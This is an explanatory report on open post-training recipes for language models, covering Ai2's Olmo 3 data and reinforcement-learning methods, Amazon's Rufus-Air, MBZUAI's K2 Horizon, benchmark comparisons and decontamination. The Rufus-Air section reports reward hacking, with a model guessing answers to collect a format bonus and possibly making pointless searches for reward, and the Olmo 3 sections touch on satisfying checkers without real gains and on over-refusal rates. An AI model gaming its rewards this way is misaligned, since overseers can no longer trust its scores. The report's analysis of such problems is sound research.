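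Ai2 made RL-Zero for research, with 7B versions for maths, code, precise instructions and general chat, and one for a mixture of these. It applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, so researchers can study how the base model's training affects the results. Ettinger and colleagues used this set-up to compare two early base models with different midtraining data. The one with too little reasoning data didn't learn to write longer answers during reinforcement learning, or pick up behaviours such as backtracking and checking. Researchers can also use RL-Zero to test for contamination, because outsiders can inspect everything the base model was trained on.

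The "Zero" in RL-Zero means that reinforcement learning starts from a base model with no post-training. The name is a little misleading, since that base model had already trained on thinking traces.

### Dolci, the post-training data

Ai2 calls its post-training data Dolci. The main sets have these sizes.

| Path | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
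| Think | 2.27 million (7B), 2.25 million (32B) | 150,000 (7B), 200,000 (32B) | 104,869 |
| Instruct | 2.15 million | 259,922 | 171,950 |
| RL-Zero (maths) | none | none | 13,314 |

The Think and Instruct SFT sets have nearly the same number of examples but very different amounts of text. SFT for the 7B Think model covered 45.4 billion tokens, compared with 3.4 billion for 7B Instruct. Nearly all of the difference comes from the thinking traces.

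In the 32B Think set, maths and science make up about 42% of the examples, code 30%, and chat and precise instructions 19%. Safety is just under 4%, compared with about 12% in Tülu 3. Many prompts appear more than once. The largest source takes its maths problems from OpenThoughts3, an open reasoning dataset that gives each problem 16 different solutions, so its 752,997 examples cover about 47,000 distinct problems.

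Most of the traces come from two teacher models. QwQ-32B wrote solutions for maths, code and precise instructions. DeepSeek R1 wrote the traces and answers for chat, safety and most of the rest. Ai2 kept QwQ's answers to precise instructions only if a program confirmed they met the constraints. For its own set of Python problems, it kept answers that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. Instruct relies more on OpenAI's models. Answers from GPT-4.1 replaced those from older GPT models, and several GPT models, including GPT-5, wrote examples of tool use.

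The gap that teacher models left in Tülu 3 therefore remains, but it is narrower because anyone can download QwQ and R1 and rerun them on the same prompts. To limit some of the traits inherited from the teachers, Ai2 removed answers that mentioned other developers, answers in which 5% or more of the characters were Chinese, and traces that reflected Chinese political values. Filters like these catch traits that are obvious in the text, but subtler habits can get through.

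To choose the mix, Ai2 started with 100,000 reasoning examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and trained a model on each combination. Adding safety data raised the Think average from 39.2 to 40.9. In a similar trial for Instruct, it lowered the average from 29.0 to 27.0, mostly because the coding score fell sharply. This seems to conflict with Lambert and colleagues' finding that safety data barely affects other skills. But adding precise-instruction data lowered the coding score by almost as much, so the safety data may have hurt coding only by diluting the code examples.

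### Delta learning

After SFT on more than two million examples, further SFT stopped helping. Ai2 continued SFT on a 7B Think model that averaged 70.3, using answers from Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba reasoning model that averages 83.2 on the same tests. The 7B model got worse on every test, and its average fell to 64.5.

Ai2 then used the same answers for DPO. For each prompt, it paired Qwen3 32B's answer, as the chosen response, with a rejected response from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model from the same family that averages only 35.1. Training on these pairs raised the student's average from 70.3 to 72.9. Its score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, while SFT on the chosen answers alone had lowered it to 52.8.

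Ai2 calls this delta learning, after a hypothesis that Scott Geng and colleagues published in 2025. They proposed that a student model learns from the difference (the delta) between the two responses in a preference pair. In their account, the chosen response has to be better than the rejected one in ways that matter, but it needn't be something the student should copy.

The DPO formula shows how this can work. An SFT step changes the weights in the direction that makes the chosen response more probable. A DPO step subtracts from this the direction that would make the rejected response more probable, so the effects of anything the two responses share tend to cancel.

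Suppose each direction has just two parts, one for Qwen's habits of phrasing and one for sound reasoning. Training on the strong model's response would move the student by +3 on phrasing and +2 on reasoning, and training on the weak model's response would move it by +3 on phrasing and −1 on reasoning. SFT on the strong response therefore mostly teaches phrasing. DPO subtracts the weak response's effect from the strong one's, which gives 0 on phrasing and +3 on reasoning. If the student already has better phrasing habits from its earlier training, SFT would damage them, while DPO would leave them unchanged.

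Real responses don't divide this neatly, and nobody has measured these parts in Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert, who worked on both recipes, calls the idea the team's intuition. He says the two Qwen models provide a "very consistent delta" and thinks DPO probably also helps the model settle on more stable ways of reasoning.

Ettinger and colleagues suggest that further SFT failed because Qwen3 32B's answers were weaker than the data the student had already seen, but this is only a conjecture. Qwen3 32B is far stronger than the student, and continued SFT can do harm for more ordinary reasons, such as a poor learning rate or a different mix of prompts. There is better evidence that contrast helps, because a second experiment also supports this.

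For Instruct, Ai2 first tried to modernise the GPT-rated pairs of its earlier recipes by using a better judge and better models to write the responses. Training on the new pairs gave an average score of 55.4, against 55.5 with the old data, probably because nearly all the responses were now good and the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed. Ai2 then had weak models write some of the responses, which raised the average to 56.3. Tülu 3 had picked the rejected response at random from the lower-rated ones, and using the worst response instead raised the average to 57.4. Pairs from the large and small Qwen models gave 57.6, and combining them with the GPT-rated pairs gave 60.4.

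Large models write longer answers than small ones, so DPO also trains the model to write longer answers. Ai2 accepted this for Think, where longer working helps, but for Instruct it limited the length difference within each chat and multi-turn pair to 100 tokens. In one trial, scores on chat and logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while maths scores were still rising, so Ai2 tuned the number of pairs.

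### Rewarding answers relative to their group

Olmo 3 uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO, and GRPO needs no value model. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Ai2 calls its version and the software around it OlmoRL.

For each prompt the model writes eight answers. If answer *i* receives reward *R_i*, its advantage is

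*A_i* = *R_i* − mean(*R_1*, …, *R_8*)

Suppose two of the eight answers to a maths problem are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training makes every token of the correct answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal, so OlmoRL drops it.

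The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step Ai2 left out. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so division would make a correct answer's advantage 1.73. The advantage would be 2.65 if only one of the eight answers were correct, and 1 if four were. Division therefore gives extra weight to problems that are very hard or very easy for the model.

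Next, training limits how far each update can go. Let *q* be the probability of a token under the current model, divided by its probability under the model at the start of the update. Each token contributes

min( *q* × *A*, clip(*q*, 0.8, 1.272) × *A* )

to the quantity that training maximises. The clip function replaces any value below 0.8 with 0.8 and any value above 1.272 with 1.272. For a correct answer, raising a token's probability helps until *q* reaches 1.272, after which there is nothing more to gain. For a wrong answer, the benefit of lowering it ends at 0.8. OlmoRL averages over all the tokens in the batch, so that each counts equally. It also multiplies each term by a correction factor, capped at 2 for the 32B model, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.

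Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If the final answer to a maths problem is right, training reinforces the whole trace, including any muddled or irrelevant steps. The maths reward doesn't check whether the trace accurately describes how the model reached the answer.

Unlike Tülu 3, OlmoRL has no KL penalty. Tülu 3 produced gibberish when that penalty was too small, but Ettinger and colleagues report that removing it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Training on a mixture of tasks also seems to limit over-optimisation. When Ai2 trained a 7B model only on precise instructions, its IFEval score rose and its chat score fell. With mixed training, the IFEval score was about as high and the chat score held up. Models trained on one domain also earned higher rewards in that domain than the mixed model did, but they didn't do correspondingly better on tests, as one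 would expect if they had partly learned to satisfy the checker without getting better at the task.

### What counts as a verifier

| Domain | Prompts in the Think set | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 30,186 | 1 if an algebra program finds the answer equal to the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Precise instructions | 30,186 | 1 if the response meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 | Based on the test cases that the submitted program passes |
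| Chat | 21,387 | A score from 0 to 1, given by Qwen3 32B |

About a fifth of these prompts aren't verifiable in the strict sense. For chat prompts, Qwen3 32B judges each response with its thinking mode off, and compares it with a reference answer if there is one. Qwen's preferences therefore influence Olmo 3 through both the reward and the preference pairs.

The code checks also depend partly on a model. For several of the datasets, GPT-4.1 rewrote the problem, produced a solution and generated the tests. Ai2 kept a problem if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and discarded the tests that failed. This removes obvious mistakes, but a test that shares an error with the solution would be kept.

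Ai2 had the 7B model try each prompt eight times and discarded those it got right more than five times, to avoid spending effort on problems the model could already solve. Ai2 reused this filtered set for the 32B model because it was short of time and compute.

### Making long answers affordable

In reinforcement learning with long reasoning traces, generating the answers takes most of the compute. In one typical run, a training step took about 1,000 seconds, and the weight update took only 125 of them. For the 32B model, Ai2 used 160 GPUs to generate answers and 64 to train on them.

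Answers averaged 14,628 tokens, but some reached the limit of about 32,000. If the GPUs wait for the longest answer in each batch, they can waste up to 54% of their computing. Continuous batching avoids this by starting a new answer as soon as any other finishes. A second change, in-flight updating, sends new weights to the generating GPUs without stopping them, so an answer can begin under one version of the model and end under a slightly later one. Ettinger and colleagues say this doesn't hurt accuracy.

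The older system generated 881 tokens per second. Continuous batching raised this to 975, better scheduling to 1,358, and in-flight updates to 2,949, which is 3.3 times the original speed. A full pass over the data for the 7B model took 14 days on 72 GPUs before these changes and 7 days on 40 GPUs after them.

OlmoRL also keeps requesting answers until it has a full batch of useful ones. The paper calls this active sampling, and Interconnects calls it "active refilling". Without it, batches shrink as the model improves, because more prompts have eight correct answers. In a trial with RL-Zero, active sampling kept the batches full and made the training loss much steadier.

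### What each stage added

The scores for the 32B Think model show the effect of each stage and of the longer run behind Olmo 3.1.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3.1 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
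| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (new kinds of instruction) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 16 capability tests | 70.0 | 72.1 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

SFT on two million worked solutions from strong teachers had already produced a strong reasoner, and the later stages added about 6 points to the average. Small score differences deserve little weight because repeated runs of IFEval vary by almost a point, and the paper gives the IFEval score after DPO as 80.6 in one place and 82.3 in another.

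The 32B Instruct model, which is supposed to answer without extended thinking, gained far more from the later stages. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 8.2% after SFT to 23.3% after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. Interconnects describes thinking and instruct models as two ends of a spectrum, measured by the number of tokens they use.

To see whether DPO was worth including, Ai2 ran 7B Think with and without it.

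| 7B Think training | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO alone improved the model more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning alone did, and cost much less, but using both worked best. Many other open reasoning recipes leave out DPO, and Lambert believes they lost a meaningful amount of performance as a result. Ettinger and colleagues also found that, after DPO, the model was more likely to solve an AIME problem at least once in 32 attempts, so DPO did more than make it more consistent on problems it could already solve.

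The table gives one evaluation for each model, and the differences between their scores are modest. Ai2 also didn't try reinforcement learning before DPO, so the results don't fully show how the order of training stages matters.

### The longer run, and an unexplained gain in safety

The first 32B Think model had 750 steps of reinforcement learning. After the release, Ai2 continued the same run to step 2,300, reusing the same prompts, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Scores were still rising when the run stopped for lack of compute.

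Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3*, lists gains in maths, logic and instruction following, and "stronger performance on coding". The paper's scores support the first three claims, but scores on the three coding tests hardly changed (−0.2, +0.1 and +0.3). A 20-point gain on IFBench accounts for more than half of the rise in the overall average. Ai2's training prompts included constraint types from IFEval itself and from a training set made to accompany IFBench, so this gain may reflect better following of checkable constraints more than better reasoning in general.

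Safety improved more than most of the advertised measures, yet the summaries of the announcement and the paper don't mention it. The safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6. On Do-Anything-Now, the role-play jailbreak test on which Tülu 3 8B's score fell so much, the score rose from 20.2 to 54.7. On harmful prompts from WildJailbreakTest, it rose from 25.6 to 71.7, but the share of that test's harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

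Olmo 3 has four unseen safety tests, whereas Tülu 3 had none. On one of the four, StrongReject, the score rose from 80.8 to 90.5, so the improvement extends beyond the tests that Ai2 watched during development.

Safety isn't one of the four domains used for reinforcement learning, so the cause isn't obvious. The chat prompts come partly from Tülu 3's SFT data and from WildChat, and may include harmful requests. If the judge, Qwen3 32B, gave refusals higher scores, the model would have learned to refuse more often. An outsider could test this by using the same judge to score responses to harmful prompts, or by removing those prompts and repeating part of the run.

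After SFT, 7B Think scored 19.3 on Do-Anything-Now. Instruct, which starts from that checkpoint, scored 90.0 after its own SFT. The two SFT sets draw their safety prompts from the same three sources. Think's lower score could come from R1 having written the answers in its set, from the trace the model writes before answering, or from the smaller share of safety data. With the checkpoints and both datasets, a researcher could change one of these at a time.

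Ai2 removes the thinking trace before it scores Think's answers for safety, so a model that spells out something dangerous in its trace and then refuses would still pass.

### The bill

Ettinger and colleagues put training for the first 32B Think model at 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days and post-training took 9. The total excludes the extra 21 days of training for Olmo 3.1, which would cost about $226,000 at the same GPU-hour rate. It also excludes the research Ai2 did to find the recipe, using models of 7B or smaller. Evaluation used between 10% and 20% of the compute for that research. According to Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, pretraining and its experiments used over 90% of the project's compute.

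Outsiders can skip most of this by starting from the released checkpoints. Even so, reasoning has increased the compute that experiments need. One pass of reinforcement learning for 7B Think takes about 6,700 GPU-hours on the improved system, more than eight times the total for the final runs of Tülu 3 8B. DPO experiments and short RL-Zero runs are more realistic for a university group.

### What came late or stayed out of reach

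Ai2 released Olmo 3 in stages. Olmo 3 Instruct came only as a 7B model in November, and the 32B version followed in December, along with improved RL-Zero models for maths and code. It is less clear when the training logs appeared. Interconnects listed them as part of the November release, and the paper lists logs for both sizes, but Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, for a December model, still lists them as "coming soon".

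The same card shows a clear advance on Tülu 3, because Ai2 has released post-training checkpoints from numbered steps within a stage, not only from its end. The card is less reliable on data. It lists the Think sets for DPO and reinforcement learning next to the Instruct ones, although according to the paper, Instruct shares only the Think model's SFT stage.

Some choices can't be repeated from files. Ai2 selected checkpoints partly through "vibe tests", in which staff read the answers and judged how good they seemed. The final 32B SFT model is a weighted merge of two runs with different learning rates, and the choice of Instruct's final checkpoint also depended on these judgments. An outsider can start from the checkpoint Ai2 picked, but rerunning the code wouldn't necessarily lead to the same choice.

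## Who else publishes recipes, and how close do the models come to the frontier?

In 2025 and 2026, several developers besides Ai2 published post-training data or detailed recipes. The table compares some of their releases with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. K2-V2 and K2 Horizon come from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), a laboratory at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi, and Rufus-Air comes from Amazon. The table also includes GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for contrast. The K2 Horizon entries are current as of early September 2026, just after its launch.

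| Release | Weights | SFT data | Preference data | RL prompts and environments | Code | Intermediate checkpoints | Pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | End of each stage | No |
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, also within stages | Yes |
| K2-V2 (70B) | Yes | Yes | None used | None used | Yes | Not among the card's links | Yes |
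| K2 Horizon 7B | Yes | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not itemised | Yes | Yes, for pretraining and midtraining | Yes |
| K2 Horizon 375B | Yes | Not itemised | Not itemised | Not itemised | Promised | Promised | Promised |
| Rufus-Air (106B) | None announced | 17 public datasets by others | None used | Sources named, final sets not announced | Public framework, Amazon's changes not announced | None announced | No |
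| GLM-4.5-Air (106B) | Yes, with the base model | No | No | No | RL framework | Base model only | No |

"Not itemised" means that IFM describes the training data as public, or promises to publish it, without saying whether this includes post-training examples.

Only Olmo 3 has every item. Of the others, K2-V2, from December 2025, comes closest. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model post-trained with "simple supervised fine-tuning" (SFT), and LLM360's model card, *K2-V2-Instruct*, links to separate datasets for pretraining, midtraining and SFT. Researchers can study how the SFT examples changed the model, but the release includes nothing on preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

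A detailed technical report can accompany a release that is much less open. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe a 400-billion-parameter model from Arcee AI, which calls it open-weight. They give the architecture in equations, with the constants they used. They also argue that open weights suit businesses because businesses need clarity about where a model's data came from. But weights alone can't show where the data came from, so customers still have to trust the developer's account.

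### Rufus-Air: eight stages on a public base model

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how a team at Amazon post-trained GLM-4.5-Air-Base, the public base version of GLM-4.5-Air. The base model is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each token through only some of its parts (the "experts"), using 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters.

The team trained the model in eight stages, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous one produced.

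| Stage | Training material | What gives the reward | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9.01 million examples | No reward | Discussed below |
| Reasoning RL | 121,161 maths, science and puzzle prompts | Programs that check answers | GPQA (science): 68.2 → 73.5 |
| Coding RL | 29,405 problems | Tests of the submitted code | LiveCodeBench: 68.6 → 75.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | About 27,000 prompts and conversations | Programs and a language-model judge | Multi-challenge (long conversations): 31.1 → 55.8 |
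| General agent | About 2,000 tool-use tasks | A program that checks the result | Tau2-Retail (customer service): 74.0 → 83.8 |
| Coding agent | About 4,000 tasks | Tests run in a sandbox | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work): 38.8 → 40.2 |
| Search agent | About 2,200 questions | A language-model judge | BrowseComp (web research): 34.2 → 37.2 |
| RLHF | 75,815 prompts | A public reward model | Arena-Hard creative writing: 38.6 → 53.0 |

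Amazon's team took all its SFT examples from 17 public datasets, wrote no new answers and hired nobody to label data. One of the datasets is the SFT set for K2-V2, and two come from NVIDIA. About a tenth of the problems in the coding RL stage come from Ai2's Dolci. Publishing data therefore makes the next developer's recipe cheaper to build.

Much of the model's performance came from SFT. Before any reinforcement learning, it already beat Z.ai's finished GLM-4.5-Air on two tests of following precise instructions and on two years of AIME. It was behind only on GPQA, by almost 6 points. The team had planned three passes over the data, but scores stopped improving during the first pass while the training loss kept falling, so they used a checkpoint from about halfway through the run.

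Chang and colleagues ordered the later stages mainly by how easily a model could exploit the reward, putting the least reliable rewards late to limit the training done under them. Instruction-following is an exception, since it uses a language-model judge but comes early. The model was already fairly good at that task and could gain little by exploiting the judge. They say this order worked but acknowledge that they didn't show it was the best one.

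The team reports an example of reward hacking from the search stage. The model at first got a small bonus for putting an answer in the required format, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. The team removed the bonus and allowed a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. A model that has memorized the answer can still get the full reward by making two pointless searches. The team looks for such cases in the transcripts but hasn't closed this loophole.

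The search stage also provides a test of a choice that Ai2 made for Olmo 3, to stop dividing each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. Suppose *k* of *G* answers succeed and the rest fail. After division, each success has an advantage of

√[ (*G* − *k*)(*G* − 1) / (*kG*) ]

Division removes the size of the reward from the result. With 16 answers and one success, the result is 3.75 whether the judge gave the successful answer full marks or 0.1 for a partly correct list. An unreliable judge often produces small differences like that by accident, and division makes them count as much as a real solution. Chang and colleagues ran the stage with and without division, changing nothing else. Scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 over the run without division, and from 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

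Chang and colleagues report that the finished Rufus-Air beats Z.ai's own GLM-4.5-Air on 19 of 20 benchmarks, all except creative writing. The gains on instruction following and tool use are very large. On IFBench, for instance, Rufus-Air scores 76.9 and GLM-4.5-Air 33.6. INTELLECT-3, a third model from the company Prime Intellect, scores 29.3. All three share a base model, so their post-training must account for most of these differences.

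Some of the 19 wins are less convincing than others. The lead on AIME 2026 is 0.2 points, while two runs of the same checkpoint on AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points. For most of the agentic benchmarks, Amazon tested all the models with the software used to train Rufus-Air, so only Rufus-Air had trained on that format. The recipe also dates from 2026 and could use answers from teacher models released after GLM-4.5-Air, which came out in 2025.

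None of the 20 benchmarks measures safety. The final stage is supposed to make responses "concise, helpful, and harmless", but the team reports only chat and writing scores for it, along with checks that other skills didn't get worse. The team also removed some of the instruction-following conversations in which the model should decline, to prevent excessive refusals. The effect on how the model handles harmful requests could be large or negligible, and outsiders can't measure it because Amazon has announced no release of the model.

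Chang and colleagues call the recipe "open and reproducible". An outsider can download the base model, the SFT datasets, the reward model and Slime, the training framework Amazon adapted. But they would have to work from a written description to rebuild the filtered prompt sets, the synthetic conversations and Amazon's changes to the software. They would also need a lot of hardware, since the full SFT run used 512 GPUs for about 13 days. That is roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, about 200 times the total for the final runs of Tülu 3 8B. Stopping at the checkpoint Amazon chose would take about 85,000 GPU-hours.

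### K2 Horizon: what came out at launch

K2 Horizon is a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) announced in its 3 September launch statement that every model comes with "weights, code, training data, and methodology". Eric Xing, IFM's founder, told Reuters (in a report carried by CNA) that the release also includes intermediate checkpoints.

The model cards for the larger models don't support this. The day after the launch, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* listed only the final checkpoint as available and said intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". IFM's *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B* uses the same wording. The 32B model wasn't finished. IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* gives scores for a "Stage1" checkpoint and says the model's data and code will be released later.

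The 7B release is more complete. According to IFM's *K2-Horizon-7B-GGUF* model card, the training data and recipe, training code and intermediate checkpoints are already public. The card gives labels for finding the checkpoints from the end of pretraining and the ends of midtraining stages, but mentions none for a checkpoint after SFT or partway through reinforcement learning.

Post-training is the least documented part of the family's training. The card for the 375B model has links headed "Pretraining Data" and "Midtraining Data" but none for SFT examples, preference pairs or reinforcement learning prompts, and neither card lists the post-training stages the models went through. IFM has said it will describe how it built and mixed any dataset it can't redistribute. A description is a poorer substitute for post-training examples than for web text, which is also a problem with the Open Source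 Initiative's definition.

IFM may well publish all of this later, but at launch, its older and weaker K2-V2 was the better choice for anyone who wanted to read the post-training examples.

### The distance to the frontier

IFM says its 375B model has "frontier-class agentic performance" and is competitive with closed frontier models. The scores below come from IFM's cards for the 375B and 32B models and cover the six benchmarks that the cards share. For the 375B card, IFM took other developers' scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis where it could and ran the remaining tests itself. The last column is a simple mean of the six scores.

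| Model | Kind of release | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | SciCode | tau3-Banking | CritPt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | Fully open, as promised | 70.2 | 87.3 | 32.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 8.6 | 45.8 |
| K2 Horizon 32B (Stage 1) | Fully open, as promised | 36.6 | 82.3 | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 1.4 | 32.6 |
| GLM 5.2 (753B) | Open-weight | 77.9 | 89.5 | 41.1 | 50.5 | 34.6 | 20.9 | 52.4 |
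| Qwen3.8-27B | Open-weight | 79.8 | 90.5 | 33.9 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 5.4 | 50.4 |
| MiniMax-M3 (428B) | Open-weight | 65.2 | 92.9 | 39.0 | 45.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 43.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 80.5 | 91.1 | 41.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 16.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | Closed | 80.9 | 91.1 | 39.5 | 52.5 | 31.1 | 21.0 | 52.7 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | Closed | 75.7 | 89.6 | 38.5 | 50.1 | 28.7 | 22.9 | 50.9 |

K2 Horizon 375B is about 7 points behind GLM 5.2 and the better closed models on this average. The leading models now score nearly the same on GPQA. The widest relative gap is on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, where GLM 5.2 and the closed models score roughly two to three times as high as K2 Horizon.

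Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with a fourteenth of the parameters, beats K2 Horizon 375B on five of the six tests. The two are closer in compute per token than their sizes suggest, because K2 Horizon uses 23 billion parameters for each token and Qwen uses all 27 billion. Still, this is a poor result for a flagship that IFM presents as a rival to the leading models.

The 375B model's card reports 18 measures. K2 Horizon leads Claude Sonnet 5 on 2 of the 15 for which both have scores, and GLM 5.2 on 3 of 17. It beats NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra on 16 of 17 and ties on the other. On GDPVal-AA, which rates professional work by comparing pairs of results, K2 Horizon has 1,441 points and Claude Sonnet 5 has 1,584. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means a judge would prefer Sonnet's work about 70% of the time. On a test of factual knowledge, K2 Horizon answers 23% of questions correctly,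 compared with 40 to 45% for the closed models, but it invents answers less often than they do.

None of these closed models was its developer's strongest in September 2026, so the gap to the frontier is larger than the table shows. IFM's own figures don't support calling the 375-billion-parameter model "frontier-level". It can fairly be called competitive with several large open-weight models, especially at using tools.

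The 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon may lead its size class. IFM reports a score of 39.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 29.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, and 73.3 against 65.7 on a mathematics competition. However, IFM chose different comparison models for different rows of its results table, and the 7B model scores highest in every row, so the table can't show where it would lose. Even if it leads its class, its Terminal-Bench score is less than half that of Claude Sonnet 5.

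The other releases with a published recipe are also well behind the frontier. Rufus-Air scores 75.6 on GPQA and 42.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the most complete release, scored 78.1 on AIME 2025 in Ai2's tests. Amazon measured 84.2 for GLM-4.5-Air and 88.3 for Rufus-Air on the same benchmark. Researchers who want to read and change a model's post-training data therefore have to work with models considerably weaker than the best in use, particularly on long agentic tasks.

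Small differences between scores from different reports mean little. Chang and colleagues tested the same models on customer-service tasks with three different language models playing the customer, and changing the customer model moved one score by 23.7 points. BrowseComp scores also depend on the test rules. IFM let its models clear their history and restart the question whenever they ran out of space, which in effect gave them several attempts, while Amazon's team deliberately allowed only one. K2 Horizon 7B scores 59.0 on BrowseComp, compared with 54.9 for GPT-5 and 37.1 for Rufus-Air, but the rules may account for much of its lead.

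### When the teacher is closed

Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air were all trained partly on text generated by other models. In *Open and Shut*, a post on his blog argmin, Ben Recht asks how this affects claims of full openness. By his standard, any team with the training data, the software and enough computing power should be able to build the model from scratch. He calls Olmo a laudable example, then lists the other models that Ai2 relied on.

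Ai2's pretraining data includes FineMath 3, a collection of mathematical web pages built with annotations from Llama, which isn't itself fully open. Recht would argue that FineMath "still counts" because it is free to download. He notes that Ai2 also used Qwen to generate some maths data for later training and, for some of the more complex reasoning, GPT-4, which he says isn't an open model "in any capacity". He asks whether this rules out full openness but gives no firm answer. He says he isn't a purist and finds the matter complicated, including how it fits with providers' terms of service.

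The reply about FineMath also applies to much of what a researcher would want to do with GPT-written answers. If a researcher suspects that the SFT data taught a model to flatter its users, they can search the published answers for flattery, delete those examples, train again and check whether the flattery stops. They need the text for this, but it doesn't matter whether a person, an open model or a closed model wrote it.

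Other experiments do need the teacher, such as giving it the same prompts with an instruction not to flatter, or having it write another 100,000 answers in the same style. If the teacher is closed, researchers can run these experiments only while the company offers the same version and permits the use.

Open-weight teachers, like the two that generated most of Olmo 3's thinking traces, avoid this problem. Rufus-Air also benefits from them. Chang and colleagues name the models that generated its SFT data, and all of them have downloadable weights, including DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The record of the data's origins is incomplete, though. One of the 17 datasets derives from conversations posted on sharegpt.com, a site for sharing ChatGPT exchanges. Another draws on five older tool-use collections whose origins the report doesn't trace.

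Teacher models also influence a dataset through filtering. Amazon's team discarded reasoning prompts that GPT-OSS-120B never solved, and for Tülu 3, GPT-4o's ratings determined which responses went into the preference pairs. The final dataset contains only the examples that were kept, so researchers also need the rejected candidates to see what was excluded and whether another judge would have chosen differently.

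*K2-Horizon-0.9B*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, describes IFM's smallest model as the product of "multi-teacher distillation" but doesn't name the teachers. In some kinds of distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which the finished text doesn't record. If IFM used this kind, publishing the text would leave out part of the training data, and outsiders would need the stored probabilities or the teachers' weights to repeat the run.

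## How are benchmark questions found and removed from training data?

A benchmark score is hard to interpret if the model was trained on the questions. Training data is contaminated if it contains benchmark questions or close copies of them, and decontamination is the work of finding and removing them. Contamination matters more late in training. In experiments with small models, *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that a model could forget a test question it had seen 144 times during pretraining, provided the training data was large enough. Post-training comes last and uses much less data, so the model has less chance to forget questions it sees then.

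### How the questions get in

Some datasets contain benchmarks because their makers built them from benchmarks. One is Flan, a large collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. In Ai2's search of the data for Olmo 3's midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets in existing collections such as Flan and NVIDIA's Nemotron data. Often the question and answer were exact copies with some template wording between them.

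Lambert and colleagues warn that collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, are also likely to overlap with existing tests. One probable reason is that people try out chatbots by pasting in benchmark questions. Users also share popular jailbreaks with each other, and the Do-Anything-Now test consists of jailbreaks already shared this way, so the same prompts appear in both the test and the conversations.

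Synthetic data can also leak benchmark content. A teacher model asked for a new coding problem may reproduce a well-known one from its own training data. A developer may also ask for questions modelled on a benchmark, as Ai2 did when it had GPT-4o write prompts using IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Those prompts may not share any sentences with the benchmark, so a search for copied text can't be relied on to find them.

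### The Tülu 3 rule

Ai2 looked for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens, and set *n* to 8. The rule has three levels.

1. A token in a test question matches a training prompt if it lies in a run of eight tokens that also appears in that prompt.
2. The test question matches if more than 50% of its tokens match the same training prompt.
3. A dataset counts as contaminated if its prompts match more than 2% of the questions in any one benchmark.

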